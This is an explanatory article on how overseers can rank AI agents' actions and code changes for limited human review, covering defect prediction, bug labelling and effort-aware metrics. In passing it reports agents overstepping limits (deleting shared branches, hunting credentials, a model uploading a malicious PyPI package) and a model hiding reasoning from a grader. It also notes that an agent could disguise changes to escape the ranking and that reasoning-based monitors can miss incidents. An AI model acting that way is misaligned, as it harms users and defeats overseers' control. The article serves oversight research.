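# Choosing which AI agent actions to inspect: defect prediction, limited review time and agents that know the ranking

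## Why most agent work goes unread

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by taking a series of actions. It runs a command, edits a file or sends a message, looks at the result, and picks the next step, sometimes for hours with no person involved. Programming is the main use so far. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the about one million actions studied in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers agents that run on Anthropic's models.

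People who deploy agents are responsible for what the agents do, and the usual way to check work is to read it. Agents now produce far more than anyone can read closely, so overseers have to choose what to read. A few items get an inspection, meaning a close reading by a person or a capable AI model, and the rest get a quick automatic check or none. Software engineers have studied a similar choice for decades under the name "defect prediction".

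### Actions, code changes and transcripts

An agent can produce a lot of work from one instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, reports that each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and sometimes to over a hundred actions.

The smallest thing to inspect is a single action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a message. The advantage of inspecting actions is that a monitor (fixed rules, an AI model or a person watching the agent) can stop one before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a Claude Code setting that works this way. File reads and searches run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, since version control keeps the old copy. An AI classifier allows or blocks each shell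 command, web request and change outside the folder.

Blocking matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as an email to a customer. Only 0.8% of the actions in the autonomy study looked irreversible. But Claude rated each action separately, and Anthropic notes that this method can't show how single actions combine into longer sequences.

A code change is a set of edits that an author submits together for review. Different firms call it a commit, a pull request or a diff. It arrives later than an action but is easier to read, because it shows the net result without the dead ends. If the change turns out to be bad, the team can revert it to restore the previous version of the code, but reverting won't undo any leak or deletion of customer data that the code caused while it was live.

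The transcript is the full record of one run: the instructions, the agent's reasoning where the system logs it, and every action with its result. In one 2026 incident, which Anthropic analysed in an assessment of four security breaches by its models, the model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet access but did. The model found a free disposable email provider, registered an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. Signing up for an email address is unremarkable by itself, and its purpose here is clear only from the order of the steps in the transcript.

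Transcripts also help with ordinary bugs. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a feature to a library for converting raw data into typed objects. Users of the library can register their own conversion functions, and the agent wrote in its transcript that the new feature would still call them. An AI reviewer tested that claim and found that the feature bypassed those functions. The finished code contained the bug, but the transcript showed the reviewer where to look.

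A complete record of an agent's work is worth little if the reader, human or machine, doesn't know which parts to open. Luo and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 339 pieces of agent-written code. With the code alone, the reviewers found 23.0% of the known problems on average. Access to the whole transcript raised that to 25.9%, though it made results slightly worse in two of the six set-ups. The reviewers had opened only about 10% of the transcript text. When a model first condensed the transcript into a list of questions tied to specific events, the figure rose to 30.4%. The known problems were themselves written by AI, from comparing each piece of code with a reference solution, so the differences between these percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

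### More work than readers

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change landed by a human developer at Meta, the company behind Facebook, grew by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of that rise to agents. If the two growth figures cover the same changes, each developer's output of code roughly tripled. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting, and Meta responded with a system that approves low-risk changes automatically.

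*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The amount of close reading each reviewer did seems to have stayed about the same, since the median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

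Reverts and follow-up fixes at the firm stayed flat, which is some evidence that the drop in reading didn't matter. But a revert only happens after somebody notices a fault, and a handful of serious faults would hardly change the rate.

In the repositories that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers, the share of agent changes that got no review has fallen steadily since about May 2025. Among projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, against 41% of refactorings (restructuring that should leave behaviour alone) and 25% of bug fixes. For human authors, the rates vary only from 8% to 14%. These projects seem to be already informally ranking agents' work by risk. At the software firm StrongDM, by contrast, agents work under the rule that code "must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and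 Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens oversight long before AI writes things no expert could follow, which is what researchers on AI oversight had mostly worried about. In leading open-source AI projects, they found fewer human review comments per line of code as output grew. Comments are a crude measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add, but the pattern fits what He and colleagues saw.

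Approving every action one by one soon becomes impractical, and people who try it suffer from approval fatigue. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they are still watching, but they step in when something looks wrong instead of checking everything. To do this, they have to follow a record that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as too dense, long and fast for most people to keep up with.

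The problem is most extreme for transcripts. Anthropic searched about 481 million of them for signs of internet access, to make sure it had found every security breach of the PyPI kind. This first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would need more than 750 working years, and ten minutes is short for runs like the ones in question, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The search confirmed four incidents, involving seven runs in all, and found no others as severe. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because its selection method left out a set that also had internet access.

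### Mistakes, overreach and concealment

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: an honest mistake, overeagerness, a goal of the agent's own, and prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. When choosing what to inspect, it helps to sort harm by how it would look to an inspector, as an honest mistake, overreach or deliberate concealment. Prompt injection doesn't need its own class, because a hijacked agent can act openly or conceal what it does.

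An honest mistake is an error about the facts. For example, the agent might think a database is for testing when the whole company shares it, or that its new feature calls a function when it doesn't.

An agent overreaches when it understands what the user wants but goes beyond what the user allowed in order to get it. One Claude Code user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it issued a command to delete them from the shared server. Another agent hit a login error and started searching the machine for other credentials. Such cases are hard to spot because nothing in the agent's reasoning looks hostile. They are also rare. In internal use of its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to bypass restrictions or access services without permission in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, all aimed at finishing the user's task.

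Deliberate concealment means that the agent acts to keep an inspector from finding out what it did. The same monitoring of Opus 5 found no evasion of oversight, though it may have missed some. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed some evidence of concealment. According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the model reasoned in one training episode about how to hide its actions from the grader, and kept that reasoning out of the scratchpad where it normally wrote its thoughts. Nearly all the severe incidents with this model involved versions that Anthropic never released.

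The last two sources can be hard to tell apart. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 made no attempt to hide evidence, and Anthropic classes its behaviour as recklessness in pursuit of the task. But the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed this incident because they accepted the model's reasoning.

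A ranking may be much better at finding problems from some of the three sources than from others. Honest mistakes are common, so there are many past examples to learn from. Overreach leaves few examples, but it tends to involve recognisable kinds of action, like deletions and the use of credentials. An agent trying to hide harm could do it through actions ranked too low for anyone to read.

### Why precision collapses when harm is rare

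A risk score estimates how likely an item is to contain or cause harm. The inspection budget is how much an overseer can read closely in a given period, measured in items, lines, tokens (the chunks of text that AI models process) or minutes. Recall is the share of all harmful items that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Adams and colleagues say a typical target for Meta's risk score is to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of all changes that go on to cause a production incident, which is a recall of 60%. Precision at that target also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful.

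Write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that the monitor flags anyway. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode provides realistic values. It flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, for a recall of 83%. (With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9% to 30%.) Suppose a monitor with these rates watches a million actions:

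| Base rate | Harmful actions | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all actions are harmless in every row. But harmful actions become a hundred times rarer, and in the bottom row 49 of every 50 flags are false alarms.

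Those flags are still useful. In the bottom row, about one in 50 flagged actions is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all actions. But at five minutes per flag, reading all 4,083 flags takes 340 hours. An overseer with 40 hours can read 480 of them and should expect to find about ten of the 100 harmful actions. To find more in the same time, the overseer needs to know which flags to read first.

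### Defect prediction and the next hour of reading

Defect prediction addresses this kind of problem. A defect prediction model learns from a project's past bugs which files or changes are likely to be faulty, and gives each new one a risk score. Around 2000, researchers showed that a program's change history helps predict where its faults will be. Later work moved from whole files to single changes, which a model can score as soon as a developer submits them. For most of that time, human reviewers and testers used the scores as advice. Adams and colleagues describe how Meta went further, so that a low score can let a change skip human review.

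Defect prediction is harder to apply to agents for at least two reasons. It was developed for code, and agents also produce actions and transcripts. It also assumes that bugs don't respond to the ranking, but an agent that knows how the ranking works might. An overseer with one more hour for review has to decide where to spend it. The options include the change with the highest score, several short changes with middling scores, the transcript of an agent nobody has used before, and a random item from the work that every monitor passed.

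## How defect prediction models are built, and what they find in agent-written code

To build a defect prediction model, researchers first have to find out which past code changes were faulty. Few projects record this. A bug tracker lists the bugs and a version history lists the changes, but the person who reports a bug usually doesn't know which change caused it. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) describes an algorithm for tracing bugs to the changes that caused them. Researchers call it SZZ, after the inventors' initials, and it is still the usual way to label past changes as faulty or not.

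### Tracing a bug back to its cause

SZZ works backward from bug fixes. To find them, it searches the messages that developers attach to their changes for bug numbers and words like "fixed". For each fix, it takes the lines that the fix altered or deleted and looks up which earlier change last touched each one. It labels those earlier changes "faulty" and treats all others as clean.

Śliwerski and colleagues illustrate this with a file that three developers edited in turn:

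| Date | Event | SZZ label |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2003 | John adds a line that divides by zero | Faulty |
| 3 April 2003 | A bug report arrives | |
| 23 May 2003 | Kate edits a second function | Clean |
| 10 June 2003 | Mary edits a third function | Clean |
| Later | A fix alters John's and Kate's lines and deletes Mary's | |

The fix touches all three developers' lines, so the trace leads to all three changes. Kate's and Mary's changes came after the bug report, so they can't have caused the bug. SZZ therefore drops them unless it has other evidence against them, such as a second bug that leads back to the same change.

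SZZ clears Kate's and Mary's changes only because of the dates, though. If the bug report had arrived in July, SZZ would have labelled all three changes faulty, just because the change that fixed the bug also edited Kate's and Mary's lines. SZZ could also miss John's mistake. Suppose he had divided by a variable without checking that it wasn't zero. The natural fix is to add a line containing the check. That fix deletes nothing, so SZZ would have no line to trace and would label John's change clean.

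*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a dataset of Linux kernel bugs, 17.47% of fixes only add lines, and in another 7.20% of cases the cause is in a different file from the fix. SZZ therefore cannot find the cause of nearly a quarter of these bugs. It also misses bugs when nobody wrote the bug's number in the commit message. In the history of Eclipse, a large programming tool, Śliwerski and colleagues could link only 47% of fixed bugs to any change.

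Linux developers often name the guilty change themselves when they fix a bug, so researchers can check SZZ against their answers. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, did this for 200 fixes. The original SZZ had a precision of 49% and a recall of 60%, which means that about half the changes it labelled faulty were innocent and it missed four in ten of the guilty ones. Several later versions, which ignore edits to comments or formatting, did slightly worse. The best method from 2025 reached an F1 score of 0.64, against 0.54 for the original. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and is low if either of them is low.)

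AI agents are much better at this job. Risse and Böhme gave an agent the fix and a list of earlier changes to the same files. The agent picked out short, distinctive pieces of text from the fix, searched the list for them and read the matches. It reached an F1 of 0.81 on the Linux data. An earlier version scored only 0.60 on bugs from Apache projects, which was still better than every older method there, but suggests the gain may be smaller outside Linux.

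Researchers trained and tested most published defect models on the older, noisier labels. Random labelling errors would mostly just blur the results, but some of the errors are probably biased towards large changes, which is a bigger worry. The more lines a change adds, the more likely a later fix is to touch one of them, whether or not the change caused the bug. Śliwerski and colleagues found that faulty changes in Eclipse touched 7.5 files on average, while other changes touched 2.6. Large changes surely contain more bugs, but part of that gap may come from the labelling method.

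Labels also arrive late, because a faulty change is labelled clean in the training data until someone repairs the bug. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes from open-source projects in which the second change repaired a bug that the first had introduced. The median gap between the two changes was 88 days, and the longest was over three years.

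### Labels for an agent's actions

SZZ works only on code that stays in a repository. A shell command or an email leaves no line of code for a later fix to delete, so a risk score for agent actions needs labels from another source.

Reverts and incidents are the closest substitutes. A revert identifies the change it undoes, so no tracing is needed. Incidents are closer to what overseers care about, and Meta already uses them to evaluate its risk score for code changes. But serious incidents caused by agents' actions are too rare to train a model on. Anthropic searched its transcripts and confirmed only four.

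User denials are far more plentiful. When a user refuses a coding agent's request to run a command, the refusal could serve as a label within seconds. But users also refuse because they have changed their minds or want a different approach, and sessions that run without approval requests produce no denials. Training a risk score on denials seems to be only a proposal so far.

Model verdicts, where a language model reads an item and decides whether it was harmful, have been tested more. Patel and colleagues started with 11,609 candidate pairs of code changes, some from developers' remarks and some from SZZ. They used language models to judge whether the second change repaired a bug that the first had caused, and after this and some simpler filters, 2,262 pairs remained. They then ran the test for the later bug on the version just after the first change, where it had to fail to show that the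 bug was already there. Only 815 pairs met this requirement. Many of the others may have been rejected for unrelated reasons, such as old code that no longer runs, but running the code is still a stronger check than a model's verdict. Most agent actions have no such test, and a model's verdict alone can repeat the agent's mistake, as happened with Anthropic's monitors in the PyPI incident.

Denials and verdicts also share a gap with most other labels, in that they exist only for items that somebody or something examined.

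### The standard features

Once the changes have labels, the model needs features, which are measurements of each change that might be related to risk. The standard set comes from 2013, when Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, tested 14 features on over 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. "Just-in-time" means that the model scores a change when the developer submits it, while the details are still fresh in the developer's mind. The features fall into five groups:

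| Group | Features | Why they might predict bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; length of the files beforehand | More code offers more places to go wrong |
| Spread | Subsystems, directories and files touched; how evenly the edits are spread | The developer has to keep track of every place that needs a change |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug | Files with past bugs tend to have more |
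| History | Earlier changes to the files; developers who made them; time since the last one | Files that many people have edited contain more bugs |
| Experience | The author's earlier changes: in total, weighted towards recent ones, and in the same subsystem | Authors who know the code make fewer mistakes |

Most of these are simple counts. The evenness of the edits is an entropy. If $p_k$ is the share of the edited lines that fall in file $k$, and the change touches $n$ files, then

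$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

A change that edits 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files scores 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, while one that edits 58, 1 and 1 lines scores 0.15. Both edit 60 lines, but the first requires the author and the reviewer to understand three files instead of one.

The models predicted faulty changes with an average accuracy of 68% and an average recall of 64%. Accuracy isn't very informative here, because if 10% of changes are faulty, a model that labels every change clean is 90% accurate. Kamei and colleagues also estimated how much a ranking that accounted for reading effort would help a reviewer with limited time. A reviewer who used it to read 20% of the changed lines would have covered 35% of the faulty changes. Reading in random order would cover about 20%, so the ranking covered about 1.75 times as many faulty changes for the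 same amount of reading. That is a useful gain, but it leaves 65% of the faulty changes unread. The calculation also treats all bugs as equally serious.

Later researchers have added features. In *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, Bludau and Pretschner (2022) added the state of the wider task that a change belongs to and the structure of the edited code, such as how deeply the new parts are nested. Across six open-source projects, inspecting 20% of lines found 14% more defects on average with these features than without them. They also note that few companies use defect prediction because its performance varies so much.

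Features that describe a code change's size, spread, purpose and history also work for changes written by agents. Agents' other actions need new features. Natural candidates are the tool used, the permissions involved, how reversible the action is and how far it departs from the user's request.

Claude Code's auto mode already uses the tool to help decide what gets checked, but through a hand-written rule, not weights learned from past harm. Anthropic's autonomy study shows that a model can rate reversibility in bulk, but nobody seems to have tested whether the ratings predict harm. In code, the rough equivalent of permissions is whether a change touches sensitive configuration files. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used file types like these as features, but to predict how much review a change would need, not whether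 it did harm. Departure from the request has had the most direct test of the four, when Anthropic tried the auto mode classifier on real cases of overreach. It is also the hardest to measure, because a model has to read the request and judge what the user meant.

### Author experience when one model writes everything

Experience is the group of standard features that doesn't carry over to agents. For a person, the number of earlier changes is a proxy for what they have learned about the code, such as which parts break easily. A model doesn't learn from its earlier changes in this way unless the project saves notes for it to read. If one model writes every change, the total grows with time but is practically the same for all the changes waiting for review, so it doesn't help rank them. When the vendor replaces the model with a new version, the account keeps its long record even though a different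 system now writes the code. Some history features also weaken, because the number of developers who have edited a file falls towards one.

Most projects have a mix of people and agents, and the version history often doesn't show who wrote what. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched over 180 million code repositories for traces of agents. They found 850,157 changes by Claude Code in data up to late 2025. Only 3.3% turned up in a search for the agent's own account, and they identified nearly all the others from a note in the commit message that credits Claude. Some other agents leave almost no trace in the changes themselves. A defect model that assumes the recorded author wrote the code would count the agent's work as part of a person's experience.

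Datasets can also attribute human-written code to agents. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked 325 changes that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent had written all the substantive code in 67% of them, the agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had written everything in 6%.

Measures of experience might still be useful if they described the person who gave the agent its task, or if they tracked the model's version instead of the author's name, but both ideas need testing. The agent's identity seems to matter little, at least for predicting review effort. Dao and colleagues trained their model on all agents but one, tested it on the one left out, and report almost no loss of performance.

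### From logistic regression to language models

The last step is a formula or program that turns features into a risk score. The simplest common choice is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{faulty}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}} .$$

In a made-up example, the weights are 0.3 for each doubling of the lines added and 0.7 for a bug fix, and the starting value $w_0$ is −3. A bug fix that adds 64 lines (six doublings) gets a total of −0.5 and a risk of 38%. A four-line change that isn't a bug fix gets −2.4 and a risk of 8%. Training finds the weights whose predicted risks best match the past labels.

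Logistic regression can't represent a rule such as "large changes are risky only in files that many people edit" unless somebody adds that combination by hand. Models built from many small decision trees learn such combinations from the data. Deep learning models also take the text of the change as input, so they could in principle detect the bug itself and not just the circumstances in which bugs tend to occur.

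So far, the extra complexity has improved predictions surprisingly little. In *Just-in-Time Defect Prediction Using Cost-Efficient Boosting Models*, Jung and Khan (2026) carefully tuned XGBoost, a popular tree-based method. It had the best average results of the models they compared, with an AUC of 0.744. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random faulty change above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Five features worked about as well as fourteen. The recall of 71% and F1 of 0.47 imply that only a little over a third of the flagged changes were faulty.

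Tuning the model and adding artificial examples of faulty changes to the training data raised recall by 19–44%, but AUC by only 1–6%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from flagging more changes, and only a little from ranking them better. An overseer with a fixed inspection budget benefits only from the better ranking.

Results on agent-written code are similar. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files containing agents' code would later be modified. A model that used the code itself reached an AUC of 0.70, while a simple one that used only the file's size and recent changes reached 0.78. When Dao and colleagues predicted review effort in unfamiliar projects, CodeBERT, an early language model for code, reached 0.52, barely better than guessing, while their tree-based model reached 0.83.

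These comparisons leave open how well a current language model would do, because CodeBERT is small and old and, in that test, was given only the description of each change. A frontier model that reads the whole change and the surrounding code comes closer to inspecting it, but costs much more to run. A few simple counts are hard to improve on when every item needs a quick score.

### Bugs in agents' changes and in people's

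Reading agents' changes before people's may not help overseers find more bugs, because agents don't seem to introduce bugs more often. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged changes by five agents with 2,275 by people, drawn from the same Python projects and the same periods. Using SZZ to identify the changes that led to bugs, they found that the share was slightly smaller for agents in each of the four periods. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and it was tiny even then.

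There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Reviewers had already rejected many of the agents' worst changes. After adjustment for the project and period, the chance of a merge ranged from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude Code, and reviewers merged about 85% of people's changes. Agents also tend to get well-defined tasks, which leave less room for mistakes. And Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified bug fixes crudely, by looking for words like "fail" and "resolve" in the message. Rahman and colleagues show that a similar search for "auth", meant to find changes to login code, also matches "Co-authored-by", the phrase that credits an agent, and that this alone created a false difference between agents and people.

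The share of agents' changes that led to bugs also fell over time. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest this may be due to better agents and more practised reviewers. But recent changes have had less time for their bugs to surface, which typically takes around three months, and this could explain much of the fall.

Instead of using SZZ, Rahman and colleagues followed each of 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged changes until it was modified or 2025 ended. With every change weighted equally, agents' lines were about 17% less likely to be modified at any given time than people's lines in the same projects. The difference is no longer significant if every line is weighted equally, because a few enormous changes then dominate the result. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the modifications to agents' code and 32.5% of those to people's. Together with the lower modification rate, these shares suggest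 that agents' code receives bug fixes about as often as people's.

Both studies use agents from 2025, which are now well out of date. Patel and colleagues tested newer ones differently, giving eleven models the 212 tasks where a person's change had introduced a bug, without mentioning the bug. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed only 14.8% without introducing the same bug. About three quarters of the successful solutions therefore had the same bug as the human one. When Patel and colleagues told the models about the bug, the average success rate rose to 91.2%.

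This shows that agents often make the same mistakes as people, but not that agents are worse, since Patel and colleagues chose tasks that a person had got wrong. In 129 of the 212 cases, the test for the bug failed because the code gave a wrong result rather than crashing. Such bugs are easy for a reviewer to miss. Asking the models to think ahead about possible problems helped, by 11 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, but often made them worse at the original task. Giving them popular sets of code review instructions didn't help.

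Agent authorship by itself is therefore weak evidence for ranking changes, at least when looking for honest mistakes in merged code. These studies don't cover overreach or concealment.

### Predicting which changes will take the most review

Most risk scores for agent-written code predict something easier to measure than bugs. Dao and colleagues tried to identify the changes that would take the most review, using only what was known at submission. They collected 33,707 changes by agents from 2,807 repositories, and labelled roughly the fifth with the most reviews and comments as high-effort. Their features included size, file types, the length of the description and whether it contained a plan.

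The model reached an AUC of 0.96 when trained on older changes and tested on newer ones. A reviewer who looked at the 20% of changes with the highest scores would have caught 69% of the costly ones. Size alone reached an AUC of 0.93, so the other features added very little. In projects the model hadn't seen, the AUC dropped to 0.65 for size alone and 0.83 for the full model. The other features clearly help there, but the 0.96 figure is too optimistic for a new project.

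*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same collection, including changes by both agents and people, and got much weaker results. Its model explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% in the time to merge. The predictions were off by one comment and 24 hours on average.

The two results are compatible, because picking out the fifth of changes that take the most effort to review is easier than predicting an exact number, especially when most changes get few comments. Time to merge also depends on things that can't be measured from the change itself, such as whether the reviewer is on holiday. A score like this could help a team decide which changes to give to its most careful reviewers, but it would be a poor basis for scheduling their work.

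Pansuriya and colleagues also predicted whether reviewers would accept a change. Their model ranks changes only somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.676. They report its F1 of 0.958 as a sign that such prediction is feasible, but the AUC is a fairer summary, because reviewers merged about 92% of the changes in the data and always predicting a merge would give an F1 of 0.957.

### Hard to review, rejected and harmful

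If these targets were interchangeable, a team could find harmful changes with a model trained on comments and rejections, which are plentiful and arrive within days instead of months.

Review effort and defect risk overlap, because large, scattered changes take longer to review and also introduce more bugs. But Pansuriya and colleagues found that the number of lines and files mattered most for predicting review effort, while the length of the title and description mattered most for predicting acceptance, and an agent can lengthen a description with almost no effort.

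In most of this research, a change can't be labelled both rejected and harmful, because SZZ finds harmful changes by tracing back from later fixes, and a rejected change never enters the code. A model trained on SZZ labels is more useful for deciding where to read more closely, because it learns what reviewers let through rather than what they already notice. All the bugs that Patel and colleagues collected came from merged changes, whose median length was only 99 lines.

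Review effort may also be a poor measure of harm. In the comparison by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, agents' changes drew more comments than people's, 2.24 on average against 1.54, but led to bugs no more often. Reviewers may just have been more suspicious of agents, or their comments may have gotten bugs removed before the merge. In the second case, more review effort could even go with less harm, because the changes that got the most attention would end up safest.

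A lack of comments is just as ambiguous. In the data that Dao and colleagues used, 28.3% of agents' changes were merged in under a minute. Hardly anyone can review code that fast. Most of these changes were small and probably fine, but they would be labeled as needing little review whether they were harmless or nobody had read them. A model trained on such labels would learn to predict that similar changes need little review. An agent that wanted to hide something would benefit from making its change look like one of these.

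A forecast of review effort is still useful alongside a forecast of harm. A reviewer with one hour left needs to know how likely each change is to be harmful and how long it will take to read.

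## Ranking by harm found per unit of reading time

Suppose six code changes are waiting for review and a defect prediction model has estimated how likely each is to be faulty. The reviewer has time to read 400 lines, which is 20% of the total.

| Change | Lines | Probability of a fault | Probability per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 100 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| C | 50 | 0.15 | 3.00 |
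| D | 400 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| E | 20 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| F | 430 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Suppose also that A and B later turn out to be faulty. A model that flagged only A and a model that flagged only B would each have been right about five of the six changes, an accuracy of 83%. Their precision and recall would also be the same. But checking the flag on A means reading 1,000 lines, while checking the flag on B means reading 100. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every change once, whatever its length.

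Effort-aware metrics measure how much harm a reviewer finds relative to the amount of reading needed to find it. In *On effort-aware metrics for defect prediction*, Çarka, Esposito and Falessi (2022) examined 152 journal papers on defect prediction and found that only 20 used an effort-aware metric.

### Probability per line

A reviewer who ranks the six changes by probability gets the order A, D, B, C, F, E. Change A is too long to read within the budget. If the reviewer skips it and reads D, that uses up the budget and gives a 0.30 chance of finding a faulty change.

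The alternative is to divide each probability $p_i$ by the effort $e_i$ that it takes to read the change:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{p_i}{e_i}$$

Researchers call this the predicted defect density. With effort measured in lines, the order becomes C, B, E, D, A, F. The first three changes take only 170 lines and include 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.37 faulty changes on average, more than D alone, which takes 400 lines. None of the other changes fits in the remaining 230 lines.

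The gap is wider if the reviewer can read part of a change and a fault is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Reading the first 400 lines of A would then find 0.20 faults on average, while reading C, B, E and 230 lines of D would find 0.54. Under these assumptions, no ranking can find more faults on average than ranking by density, because the reviewer always reads the lines most likely to contain a fault first.

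Ranking by density can give a slightly worse selection when each change must be read in full or not at all. If D had a probability of 0.38, it would still rank fourth, but reading D alone would be slightly better than reading C, B and E. Such errors matter less when each change takes up a small share of the review time available. All these figures also assume that reviewers notice the fault in every faulty change they read, which is optimistic.

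### Scoring a ranking

The most common effort-aware metric is recall at 20% effort. If there are $N$ faulty changes in total, and the reviewer gets through $n$ of them before using up 20% of the lines, then

$$\text{Recall@20\%} = \frac{n}{N}.$$

The 20% figure comes from findings that about 80% of bugs are in about 20% of files. Fu and Menzies (2017) admit in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* that 20% is not a special number.

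PofB ("proportion of bugs") is the same calculation for a reviewer who ranks by probability. NPofB is its normalised form, for a reviewer who ranks by density. The number after the name is the percentage of lines read. In the example, PofB20 is 0% because the first change on the list exceeds the budget, and NPofB20 is 50% because the reviewer finds B but not A.

The difference is also large in real projects. Çarka and colleagues tested ten kinds of model on 14 projects and found that ranking by density instead of probability raised the share of faulty classes found at 20% effort by 224% on average. The gain was 414% at 10% effort but only 11% at 90%, since almost any order finds most of the faulty classes when the reviewer reads nearly everything. Some of these percentages are high because the starting values were close to zero. At 20% effort, the same model scored best on both PofB and NPofB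 in only 12% of cases, so a team that chose its model by PofB would usually have picked the wrong one for a reviewer who ranks by density.

Popt summarises the whole ranking in one number instead of picking one budget. It uses a curve that shows the share of faulty changes found at each share of lines read. If $S$ is the area under this curve, the score of a ranking $m$ is

$$P_{opt}(m) = 1 - \frac{S(\text{optimal}) - S(m)}{S(\text{optimal}) - S(\text{worst})}.$$

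The optimal order starts with the shortest faulty change and leaves all the clean ones to the end, and the worst order is the reverse. Popt is therefore 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for the worst possible one and about 0.5 for a random one. In the example, if the curve rises steadily while the reviewer works through a faulty change, the optimal area is 0.8375 and the worst is 0.1625. Ranking by density gives an area of 0.7075, so

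$$P_{opt} = 1 - \frac{0.8375 - 0.7075}{0.8375 - 0.1625} \approx 0.81.$$

Ranking by probability gives an area of 0.5125 and a Popt of 0.52, hardly better than a random order.

The last metric, initial false alarms, is the number of clean changes that the reviewer reads before the first faulty one. It matters because people stop using a tool whose first suggestions are all wrong. Here the ranking by probability looks better:

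| Measure | Ranked by probability | Ranked by density |
|---|---|---|
| Changes read within 400 lines | None | C, B, E |
| Recall at 20% effort | 0% (PofB20) | 50% (NPofB20) |
| Popt | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Initial false alarms | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the last row is misleading because a reviewer must read 1,000 lines to reach the first hit. The initial false alarms metric counts items and ignores their length, a flaw it shares with accuracy.

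### A fault that costs ten times as much

All these metrics treat one faulty change as being as bad as another. Suppose that change A affects how a shop charges its customers, and that a fault in it would cost ten times as much as a fault in any of the others. The score then needs a severity $s_i$:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{p_i\, s_i}{e_i}$$

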